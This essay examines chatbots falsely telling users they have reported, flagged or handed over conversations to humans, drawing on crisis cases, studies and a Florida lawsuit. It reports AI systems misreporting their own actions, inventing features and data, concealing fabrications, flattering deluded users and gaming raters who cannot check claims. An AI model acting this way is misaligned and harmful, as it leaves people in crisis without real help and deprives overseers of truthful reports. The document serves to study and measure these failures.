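Even rational people can be misled in this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into a delusional spiral. Restricting the chatbot to facts made spirals less common but did not end them. If this holds for real users, a ban on false claims of reporting would help, but a chatbot could still mislead by choosing which facts to mention.

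The logs and interviews support parts of this argument. Mehta and colleagues found a lasting association between a chatbot's delusional messages and the user's later messages. Yang and colleagues found that people treated the chatbot as an authority while rejecting their relatives' doubts. Such a user might well accept the chatbot's report of what an outsider thinks more readily than the views of actual outsiders.

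But none of these studies separates the effect of a supposed third party from the effect of the chatbot's general agreement. Moore and colleagues did not list a need to tell the authorities as a theme in 17 of the 19 logs, and those users became delusional too, so supposed confirmation by a third party is not necessary for a severe spiral. It might still make one worse, as it seems to have done for Brooks in mid-May, but no one has yet used the 19 logs to test that.

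### Whether a supposed report replaces a real one

The other proposed harm is delay, because someone who thinks a report has been made has less reason to make one. There is less evidence for this harm, since chat logs don't show whether users later made a report themselves.

Two researchers read every message in the logs that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. So they often did not offer a real referral soon after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, when one mattered most.

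A handover message like the one Shamblin received might count as discouraging self-harm, but it could also match the code for misrepresented abilities. An evaluation that used only the first code would count the message as a safe reply, even though no human was taking over the conversation.

Moore and colleagues suggest exploring a service in which crisis responders review flagged chats and step into the conversation. ChatGPT falsely told Shamblin that something very similar was happening. If a company builds such a service, false claims of a handover will become more dangerous, because users will have good reason to believe them.

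Some users notice when a chatbot contradicts itself about what it can do. One participant complained that the chatbot sometimes claimed to have access to everything and sometimes denied it, and wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." Such a user might distrust a chatbot's false claim that it had reported the conversation and look for help elsewhere, but might also distrust a real hotline number.

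The sample also makes delay hard to detect, because many participants came through a support group and had already found other people to talk to. Family members and journalists supplied or referred some logs, which slightly reduces this problem.

Interviews are the better method for this question. Interviewers could ask whether the chatbot ever claimed to have told someone, whether the user believed it, and what the user did in the following days. They could then check the order of events against a timestamped chat log.

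### Counting false escalation claims

The researchers have published their codebook and annotation tool, so others can add codes and run them on logs they have permission to use. A code for false escalation claims would need a narrow definition, limited to statements that the chatbot has reported, flagged or handed over the conversation, is doing so, or will. The examples should include near misses that the code excludes, such as a hotline number, an offer to help the user write to support, or a character in a story who calls the police.

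Gemini could then search for words such as "flag", "escalate" and "review" in the 83,342 messages it has already marked. This would take little effort but would miss claims in unmarked messages, so a second search should cover those. People would then need to read every match. Moore and colleagues did this for the most sensitive codes, and their two readers kept only 82 of the 133 messages that Gemini had marked as expressing violent thoughts. If there were too many matches to read, a random sample of about 100 would give the precision to within roughly ten percentage points, a much closer estimate than 14 messages can give.

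A raw count of false claims would still not be very informative, because most users never ask a chatbot to report anything. The share of requests for a report or a human that led to a false claim would be more useful, so the researchers would also need to code those requests. They would need to count separately the claims made without any request, as the one in Shamblin's chat may have been.

Cases where the chatbot urges the user to contact someone outside the chat need a separate code, which should record whether the chatbot or the user first raised the idea. The existing rule that excludes drafted letters would have to be dropped, since a draft can show whom the chatbot expected the user to contact.

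The tool can also measure what tends to follow a given kind of message. Moore and colleagues used it to compare how often one code appears within three messages of another with the rate expected by chance. They found that a chatbot was 1.3 times as likely to misrepresent its abilities after a user had treated it as a person. The same comparison could test whether, after a false escalation claim, users endorse a delusion more often or stop asking for human help. A window of hours or days would suit the second question better than three messages.

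Anyone counting these claims should keep the hidden entries and alternative replies that Moore and colleagues removed from the chat logs. ChatGPT's full export can record tool calls as well as messages, so the hidden entries could show whether the chatbot had called any tool when it claimed to be filing a report. Where a user had regenerated a reply, the researchers kept only one branch, and the discarded branches could contain claims that the user saw and then replaced. Only ten of the 19 logs came as full exports. Most of the others are PDF or Word files, which contain little beyond the visible text.

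## Why a language model reports actions it did not take

If a ChatGPT export shows no tool call behind a claimed report, there are five plausible reasons the model wrote the claim. It may have learned the wording from support staff who could escalate a complaint. It may lack accurate information about which tools it has. Its training may have rewarded satisfying replies that raters could not check. It may be complying with a user who demands action, or staying consistent with what it wrote earlier in a long conversation.

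Several of these causes can operate at once, but they would have different effects, so experiments could tell them apart. No published experiment appears to have done this for false escalation claims. The evidence comes from similar falsehoods, such as models describing menus that do not exist or claiming to have run code that they never ran.

### A real report and a false one in the log

Suppose two companies run the same chatbot, but only one has connected it to a tool that files reports. A user of each company's chatbot asks it to report the conversation.

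| Entry in the log | Company with a reporting tool | Company without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tools listed in the system prompt | Web search, report filing | Web search |
| Tool call from the model | A request to file a report, with a category and a summary | None |
| Result from the software | Case 4471, received | None |
| Text the user sees | "I have reported this conversation. The case number is 4471." | "I have reported this conversation. It is marked as high severity." |
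| Record at the company | Case 4471 in the safety team's queue | None |

The user sees only the text, which is worded just as confidently in both columns. A case number alone does not prove that the chatbot escalated the conversation, because a model without a tool could make one up. The best evidence in the log is the tool result, because the software, not the model, writes it.

Even a real tool call does not guarantee that a person receives anything. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project in which several Claude models worked as agents with access to email. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, though a log would show hundreds of genuine tool calls.

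ChatGPT made two different kinds of error when it told Allan Brooks that it had raised a flag manually and that his words had raised one automatically. The conversation log showed that the first claim was false, but it could not show whether the second was true.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, draws on a similar distinction between false statements that contradict the prompt and those that contradict the training data or the outside world. As an example of the first kind, it reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably got 1. A model that checked the conversation in the same way could notice that a tool call was missing.

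### A support bot that described a missing feature

OpenAI's support bot made up a way to report a problem for a user who was neither distressed nor deluded. In October 2025, the journalist Tiernan Ray wrote in ZDNET that the ChatGPT app on his iPad froze whenever he enlarged its window, and that he could reproduce the fault on a second iPad.

The bot first suggested restarting and reinstalling the app. When that failed, it told the user to report the bug inside the app, through an option it said was usually under the account or support menu, and added that this would help the developers get logs. The app had no such option. Its "Report" command was for objectionable content in a chat, such as violence or self-harm.

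When Ray pointed this out, the bot agreed with him. He then emailed support, where an automated system sent him to the same missing menu and again admitted the mistake when he objected. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had no bug-reporting portal for ordinary users of the app.

The bot told Ray how to file a report himself but did not claim to have filed one, so this was not a false escalation claim. The error is closely related, though, and it came in a short, calm exchange about a window, so a chatbot can invent a reporting channel without distress or a delusional spiral. The bot's advice also resembled what most other apps offer, and Ray was surprised that ChatGPT lacked a feature that is standard in software.

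When Ray tried the bot again later, it told him at the start that he could not report a bug in the app, and asked for a description that could go to the developers. He took this change as progress, and it probably was, but he does not say whether any description reached a developer, and users can't check the new offer any more easily than the old menu.

Chatbots also refer people to outsiders over ordinary problems. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice* summarised a report by the technology site 404 Media, which had received dozens of AI-generated requests in recent months. One came from a man in Russia who had lost 13 years of Instagram photos when his account was banned. After he exhausted the appeals process, ChatGPT suggested contacting journalists and drafted the email.

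The Tom's Guide writer then asked ChatGPT about a locked Instagram account and an iPhone without normal service, and it gave ordinary troubleshooting advice both times. This does not contradict 404 Media's reporting, because the man in Russia had already tried the ordinary steps and wanted another route, while the writer's prompts described new problems.

In *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes something closer to the cases of delusion. He writes that ChatGPT praised his unusual questions, then told him that he had made a critical discovery about the system and should report it to OpenAI's headquarters, which he did. He describes himself as an amateur delighted by the praise, not as someone in crisis.

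### Wording learned from people who could act

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing that includes help pages and messages from support staff. When an employee writes that they have escalated a complaint, they have usually done something in another system, but only the sentence appears in the text. A model can learn that such a sentence follows a complaint without learning that an action has to come first.

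If this is the main cause, base models should already make false escalation claims before any training as assistants. The claims should also be more common when a request resembles a support ticket, and should use the vocabulary of customer service. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks fit the last prediction because they named teams, gave a severity level and promised a review. The support bot's menu path, which would have been right for many other apps, also fits.

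Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones. Their bound, leaving out small correction terms, is:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

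The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The location of a menu item in one version of an app and the existence of a tool in one product are similar kinds of facts.

The same mechanism produces false claims about other companies' products. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* describes how Soundslice, a sheet music site, began receiving screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had told people to create a Soundslice account and import a simple text notation for guitar to hear it played. Soundslice had never supported that notation but, as the post's title indicates, it then added the feature. If a chatbot falsely claims to have already sent a report, no company can make that claim true afterward.

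The phrases a model learns in training explain how its false reports are worded better than they explain why the reports persist. Support staff also write that they cannot do something, so the training text contains honest refusals. Something else must lead the model to produce the reassuring sentence instead.

### Uncertainty about its own tools

A model cannot reliably learn from training which tools it will have in a particular chat. OpenAI's help page on whether ChatGPT tells the truth says that search, data analysis and a research feature may be available depending on the user's plan, so the same model can have a tool in one conversation but not in the next. It learns which tools it has mainly from the system prompt.

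Models also misidentify themselves. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to stronger models but had not done so here. A chatbot that is wrong about which model it is may well be wrong about whether it can message a safety team.

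If a model makes false claims because it lacks information about its tools, one sentence in the system prompt stating that it cannot send reports should sharply reduce them. Taking away a familiar tool should increase them, because the model has learned to write "I ran this" after actually running something. The support bot's improvement fits this explanation, since it stopped inventing the menu and began to state that none existed. However, Ray does not know what OpenAI changed, and the company may have retrained the model instead of giving it better instructions.

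This explanation does not account for everything ChatGPT wrote. When Zane Shamblin asked whether it could bring in a human, it replied that it could not do that itself. So the model could answer a direct question truthfully, though not reliably. A system prompt might help partly by making the model more likely to give the true answer when it is needed.

### Rewards for claims that nobody can check

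After training the base model, the developer teaches it to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. In one common method, the developer collects people's ratings of replies, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and uses the second model's scores as a reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

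Kalai and colleagues make the related argument that most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally capable model that admits uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. On the tenth, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

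The paper is about factual questions, but its argument also applies to claimed actions, with one change. A guessed birthday may be right, but a model without a reporting tool is always wrong when it claims to have reported something, so the relevant probability is that the rater will believe the claim.

Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose raters score replies from 0 to 1 and see only the text. "I have flagged this for our safety team" earns 0.8 if the rater believes it and 0.1 if the rater realises that it is false. "I cannot send reports, but here is the support address" earns 0.5, because it is honest but leaves the user with work to do. If raters catch the false claim one time in ten, its average score is:

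0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The false claim scores 0.23 points higher on average than the honest reply, so training would push the model towards it. The two replies would score equally if raters caught the false claim about 43% of the time. If raters still caught only one in ten, the score for a caught false claim would have to fall to −2.2 to make the two replies equal.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind. The instructions for a test would state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points, while a correct one earned 1 and "I don't know" earned 0. If p is the chance of being marked correct, the expected score for answering is:

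p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the target, t. A mistake loses one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%.

The penalty would stop false reports only if the grader could detect them. Suppose a model has no reporting tool, and has enough information to be certain that its claim is false. If the grader accepted the claim 90% of the time, p would be 0.9, and making the claim would still raise the model's expected score at any target below 90%. Showing the grader the tool log would fix this, because a missing call is easy to see there. Kalai and colleagues note a similar weakness in tests graded by language models, which sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

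If the reward explanation is right, false claims should be most common for actions that raters could not see, such as sending a report, working overnight or checking a database, and rarer for actions with a visible product, such as writing a poem. They should also become more common during post-training, and less common if the developer repeats that training with the tool log visible. Only a developer could easily run that comparison, and no one, including OpenAI, appears to have published one.

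The numbers above could also be wrong, because raters may dislike a chatbot that announces it has reported the conversation, and a developer may instruct them to penalise any claim to have acted. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some common falsehoods. The example shows that the reward can favour a false report, but not that it did so in GPT-4o.

### Pressure from the user and from earlier replies

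Sycophancy makes a model more likely to claim falsely that it has reported a conversation when the user wants it reported. When Brooks demanded proof that ChatGPT had reported itself, it made a more detailed claim. OpenAI admitted, in an account quoted by Georgetown Law, that the model update it withdrew in April 2025 had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A model that does this might also tell an angry user that his complaint had gone to the right people, or encourage a frightened user to write to an agency.

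If sycophancy is the cause, the user's tone should change the answer. A neutral question about whether the chatbot can send reports should usually produce an honest no, while an order to send one should produce a claim that it has. The support bot withdrew its invented menu as soon as Ray objected, and the email system did the same. Ray was right, so agreeing with him made the replies more accurate, but a user who pressed just as hard for a false reassurance might have got one.

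Landymore's account of ChatGPT's voice mode is evidence against treating every error as flattery. A content creator called Husk asked how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", and ChatGPT said three. Husk told it that there were four, and during the argument ChatGPT spelled out the word correctly about five times while still insisting on three. Eventually it appeared to give up, but when he asked whether it now agreed, it repeated the wrong number.

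That behaviour looks more like consistency with an earlier answer. Once the assistant has claimed something, it is more likely to repeat the claim in its next reply. Mehta and colleagues found such an effect in delusional conversations, and it would explain why ChatGPT kept to its false report when Brooks asked for an update.

A simple experiment could test whether a model's earlier false reports lead to later ones. Researchers would replace a false report in a conversation with an honest refusal, then ask the model for a status update. If so, false updates should become much rarer. Otherwise, the user's demands or the model's training are more likely to be responsible. Researchers could also test how much a long conversation matters by asking for the update in a new chat that contains only a neutral summary.

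### Tests of claimed work

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the best-known study of invented actions, which is now mainly of historical interest. It tested a pre-release version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, in more than a thousand conversations with human testers and AI agents. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In 71 conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

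In one exchange, a tester asked for a large random prime number. The model supplied a number and claimed to have tested it, but the number was divisible by 3. When the tester pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error, then explained why it could no longer recover the original. As with Brooks, a request for evidence produced more invented detail, although this tester had no delusion to encourage.

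Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models did. Reasoning fixes letter counting, but this finding suggests that it may not fix false claims of action. One explanation Transluce suggested is that training may reward only a correct final answer, with no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. Another is that these models lose access to their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, so a model that is asked how it got an answer may have to reconstruct the method.

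Another of Transluce's explanations was that a model trained with tools gets confused when a tester removes them. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes their abilities and safety tests, supports the premise, since the released models could browse the web and run Python while reasoning. Many claims to have run code would therefore have been true in the released product, so Transluce's figures do not show how often ordinary users met the behaviour. But ChatGPT had no reporting tool either, so the test without tools is a fair comparison for false escalation claims.

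Reasoning models leave more evidence of why they make false reports. In a post about o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, Halstead and Westover describe asking the model for the output of a piece of code and insisting that it follow the algorithm exactly as written. They report that with certain difficult requests, the model's reasoning often showed that it was deceiving the user on purpose. They suspect the cause is OpenAI's method of teaching models to reason about written rules before answering, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. They say that when a model does not write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception is to blame.

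When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test of related behaviour in which it removed the images from questions about charts. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI put the rate of deceptive replies at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The chart test resembles a missing tool call, since the model needed an input it did not have and should have said so. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and neither included requests to report a conversation.

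ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether models notice when they lack the tools for a task. It includes 700 tasks, some of them impossible with the tools provided. GPT-4o scored 37.0 out of 100. This is good evidence that a version of the model behind ChatGPT had trouble recognising the limits of its tools, but the benchmark scores a model's planning, so it would not detect a model that planned nothing and claimed success.

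Newer models still invent things. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In one, a model could not find the information it needed, made up data and at first tried to conceal this, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's *OpenAI разкри нови случаи на обезпокоително поведение на ИИ*, which draws on a news agency report. In another, a model tried to upload files it had written itself so that it could cite them as sources.

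The uploads show why a tool log may not be enough as models gain more tools. When a model uploads evidence it wrote itself, both the tool call and the file are real, so someone also has to check who wrote the file.

These incidents do not show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which ones to disclose. The best available evidence of a trend is still the replay of delusional conversations by Moore, Mock and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 misrepresented its abilities far less often than GPT-4o. Invented claims have become rarer in the tests with comparable figures, but they have not stopped.

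### Whether simulated users would expose a false report

McGill University describes a test in which researchers posing as a person with subtly delusional ideas asked Google's Gemini for London's tallest buildings with public access. When the supposed user said he was going to the tallest one to share his message with the world, Gemini wished him clarity and inspiration. A person could tell from the conversation alone that this reply was dangerous, but a false claim to have alerted someone is harder to spot because the same reassurance would be appropriate from a chatbot that really could do so.

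Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech released in 2025, automates this kind of test. One model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns in each of 30 conversations with the chatbot under test. Another model then grades the replies for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and for risky behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. The simulated user might ask for a report, but nothing guarantees that it will.

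Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each on eight models and scored the replies for confirming delusions, enabling harm and offering a safety intervention. The models offered an intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Fixed scripts make models easy to compare, but a model will rarely make a false claim of human review if the scripted user never asks for it.

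Scoring is the larger problem. As with the coded chat logs, a grader who reads only the conversation could count a false claim of a handover as a safe reply, and the chatbot that made it might outscore one that admitted it could not provide human help. Weilnhammer and colleagues (2026) simulate users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities and score each turn for clinical risks. Scoring each turn could detect a reply that leaves someone without help, but a grader would still need to know whether the promised help was real.

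None of these tests can therefore be relied on to catch a false escalation claim unless the simulated user asks the chatbot to file a report or bring in a human at a set point, and the grader has the list of tools and the tool log. The grader should then check every claimed action against the log before judging whether the reply was kind or safe.

The same setup could test most of the causes. An experimenter could vary whether the system prompt states that no reporting tool exists, whether the user asks calmly or insists, and whether the request comes in a new chat or after 50 turns of shared delusion. Running 100 conversations for each of the eight combinations would take 800 conversations and measure the rate of false claims in each group to within about ten percentage points. A large drop when the prompt states that no tool exists would suggest ignorance, a large rise when the user insists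 would suggest sycophancy, and a large rise after 50 turns would suggest consistency. Adding a working reporting tool would show whether the model calls it or only claims to.

Such an experiment would not need a vulnerable person, and its results would not depend on which users chose to publish their chats.

### Whether "lying" is the right word

Many people who encounter these claims call them lies. Futurism used the word for what ChatGPT told Brooks about its report, and the Soundslice post used it for a feature ChatGPT had invented. There are good reasons to use it, since the statements were false, specific and likely to mislead, and an OpenAI employee who wrote them would have been lying. "Hallucination" can make the conduct sound like an accident for which nobody is responsible. It is also a poor description because, as Kalai and colleagues note, the error differs fundamentally from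 human hallucination.

The argument against calling these claims lies is that lying usually requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false and to intend to deceive. A 2025 Anthropic study of honesty and lie detection uses a narrower test, looking at models that generate statements "they believe to be false". Even on that test, a false claim to have filed a report is a lie only if the model internally represented that no report existed. The transcript cannot show whether GPT-4o did, because it did not write out any reasoning for Brooks.

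There is indirect evidence on both sides. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier research, that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are correct. ChatGPT also told Shamblin that it could not bring in a human, so it was able to produce the true statement. But it may have done so because his question invited doubt, just as Brooks's order invited a claim of success. If a model's answer changes with the phrasing of the question, it is hard to identify any one answer as its belief.

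Repeated questioning could provide better evidence of whether a false report is a lie or a confabulation. An experimenter could copy a conversation just after the false report and ask the model in each copy, with different wording, whether it had called a reporting tool. If it correctly answered no in nearly every copy, that would support calling the report a lie, because the model had the information and wrote the opposite. If its answers varied, "confabulation" would fit better. Anthropic's researchers found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best techniques they studied for making models more truthful. If such a prompt removed false reports, that would also suggest that the model could have told the truth all along.

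The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect. The second description fits a system trained to please raters quite well, though "care" is a word for a human attitude. AI Digest leaves open whether the agents lied, writing that their emails contained errors, hallucinations, "or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts".

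"Confabulation" is the better word for ChatGPT's false reports in 2025, because the evidence shows invented statements but not intent. "Lying" is easier to defend for the reasoning models. Halstead and Westover read a plan to deceive in o3-mini's reasoning, and if OpenAI's account of its 2026 incident is accurate, the concealment implies that the model was keeping track of what it was hiding. A written plan is still imperfect evidence, since the model also generates the reasoning text, which may not match the process that produced the answer.

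Neither word settles who is responsible. OpenAI warns users on its help page about fabricated quotes and citations and asks them to verify important information, but Brooks could not have verified a flag inside the company, though the company could have. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. This does not excuse the false reports, because ordinary software can detect a missing tool call, and a developer could use it to block any reply that claims an action the log does not contain.

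## Company documents, laws and government filings

A developer can stop its chatbot from misleading users by blocking invented reports, but a person still needs to find out when someone is in danger. OpenAI described how it handles users in danger in four posts published between August 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, the company detects a possible risk and trained staff then review it. The other, from October 2025, deals mainly with ChatGPT's own replies and with how many users are in distress. OpenAI does not mention a tool that lets the model itself file a report in any of the four.

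### When OpenAI involves a person

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations about planned violence against others to human reviewers, but relied on ChatGPT's replies in cases of self-harm. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to steer suicidal users towards help, which meant the 988 line in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. Another person therefore became involved only if the user called.

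The same post listed plans that would have made calling easier, such as one-click messages with suggested wording to friends or relatives, which the user would still have had to send.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations. Lawyers for Florida, which is suing the company, object that OpenAI does not require teenagers to link their accounts, so many parents will never receive an alert. The controls would not have helped Allan Brooks, Zane Shamblin or Joshua Enneking, who were all adults.

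In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to the police. By April 2026 its wording was firmer, and it wrote in a post that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. It added that its criteria were flexible because a user may not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. The post does not mention whether the company still keeps self-harm cases from the police.

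The biggest change for suicidal adults came on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in.

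heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts and is available in most countries.

Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than four hours, so a review within the one-hour target could have led to a contact being alerted long before it ended. But he would have had to name a contact, and by then he had been avoiding his family for weeks. Because the feature is optional, it is least likely to cover people who have withdrawn from everyone they might nominate.

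Trusted Contact also makes false escalation claims harder to recognise, because ChatGPT can now truthfully tell a user that a person may hear about the conversation, in words close to the ones it used falsely in 2025. OpenAI's description adds to the confusion by stating that "ChatGPT will send" the notification, where "ChatGPT" means the service and not the model that writes the replies. Users can still be sure that no trusted contact can receive an alert if nobody has accepted their invitation, whatever the chat window shows.

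ChatGPT now has a real process similar to the rule it reportedly described to Enneking. If users have enrolled a contact, what they write can set off a review. However, any alert goes to a friend or relative, and asking the model to send one is not a listed trigger.

### How many people such claims could reach

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users might be in a mental health emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The post gives only percentages. The figure of 560,000 people a week comes from applying the 0.07% to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently stated, as Santa Clara University notes.

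OpenAI warned that its methods were still developing, so the estimate might change materially. It also said that it accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among ten million people, the test would flag 1,000 who are ill and about 10,000 who are not. ChatGPT's figures could be distorted in the same way. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.03% of all users, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes. It will also have missed people, and OpenAI did not publish either error rate.

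The estimate covers a single week. The number over a year would be larger because different people have episodes in different weeks. The estimate also describes users in autumn 2025, after OpenAI had replaced the model that Brooks and Shamblin talked to.

A second figure in the post is more relevant to false claims that a human is coming. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts this to 1.2 million people a week. Shamblin and Enneking belonged to this group. The group overlaps with the 560,000, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

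Neither number measures how many people received a false escalation claim. Most users in distress never ask a chatbot to report anything, and some who did receive such claims were not in crisis. But at this scale, even a rare fault could matter. If ChatGPT made a false claim to one in a thousand of the 1.2 million, 1,200 suicidal people would receive one every week.

OpenAI could have measured this, and its October post shows it had some of the means. The company described defining bad replies, measuring how often they occurred and retraining the model. It reported that the updated GPT-5 met its standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the version from two months earlier. Clinicians who compared the updated model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39% fewer undesired ones. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77%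 of the time, and OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the standards. The post does not mention false claims of escalation among the failures OpenAI looked for.

### Developers' rules on what a chatbot may claim about itself

The October post also summarises changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Under the changes, models should support users' real-world relationships, avoid "affirming ungrounded beliefs" linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. These changes concern delusional spirals in general. A model could follow all four and still falsely tell a user that it had filed a report, since that claim affirms no delusion and might sound caring.

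The Model Spec's honesty rules come closer to addressing false claims of escalation. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI asks the model to be forthright about its capabilities and actions, and an invented incident report breaks that rule. But a model trained to meet a written standard does not always do so, and OpenAI has published no figures on how often ChatGPT misreports escalation.

Anthropic takes a more practical approach in the system prompts it publishes for its chatbot Claude. The prompt for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, instructs Claude to tell dissatisfied users that they can press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to the company. When users ask how the product works, Claude is told to say that it does not know and refer them to the support site. These instructions give Claude a true answer when an angry user wants the company to hear about a problem. However, they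 do not forbid false claims of reporting, and the thumbs-down button is a poor way to report an urgent problem.

Steven Adler drew a similar lesson from Brooks's transcript and recommended that companies keep a chatbot's account of its own features accurate, so that it can answer honestly when a user asks what it can do. This would take little work, since a developer knows which tools it has connected. Anthropic partly does this by telling the model, in its prompt, which questions it cannot answer. OpenAI does not mention such a step in any of its four posts, and no developer is known to have taken it because of Adler's recommendation.

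According to Nolan, he also wanted companies to staff their support teams properly, use the safety tools they already have, and nudge users to end long chats and start new ones. OpenAI's break reminders are close to the last suggestion, but a user who takes a break can return to the same conversation, with all its earlier turns. In October the company also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The four posts contain nothing about support staff, who failed to pass on Brooks's complaint.

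### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) fall under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida is trying to treat ChatGPT's failures as consumer deception, so the suit might seem the natural place to challenge a false promise of human help.

The state's lawyers mention one such case, writing that ChatGPT told Enneking it would escalate his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, "and then it didn't." Their source is his mother's lawsuit, so the passage adds no independent evidence. It appears in a list of cases in which ChatGPT allegedly fuelled violence, not in the count on deception.

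The state's lawyers leave the false claims out of their accounts of the other two cases. They describe how ChatGPT directed Brooks to government agencies and told him that surveillance was probable, but not how it later claimed to have reported itself. They quote several of ChatGPT's messages to Shamblin but omit its claim to be handing over the conversation. They also misstate Adler's findings, writing that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications, when that figure comes from a single conversation.

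The deception count lists five practices. Florida accuses OpenAI of:

- falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe
- exaggerating its ability to carry out complex tasks
- giving it human characteristics through first-person pronouns and emotive language
- falsely claiming adequate safety testing
- failing to warn of its dangers

None of these covers a false statement that a person is reading a conversation or that help is on the way.

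The law could still apply to a false claim of escalation. Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. ChatGPT's claim to Brooks would probably pass the first part of this test, because it made even a former OpenAI safety researcher doubt what he knew. Detriment is harder to show for Brooks, who lost a few hours, than for Enneking, if he waited for police who were not coming.

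Florida's third accusation treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotive language as representations by OpenAI. If a court accepts this, it could easily treat "I have flagged this" the same way, even if OpenAI argues that the statement came from software and not from the company.

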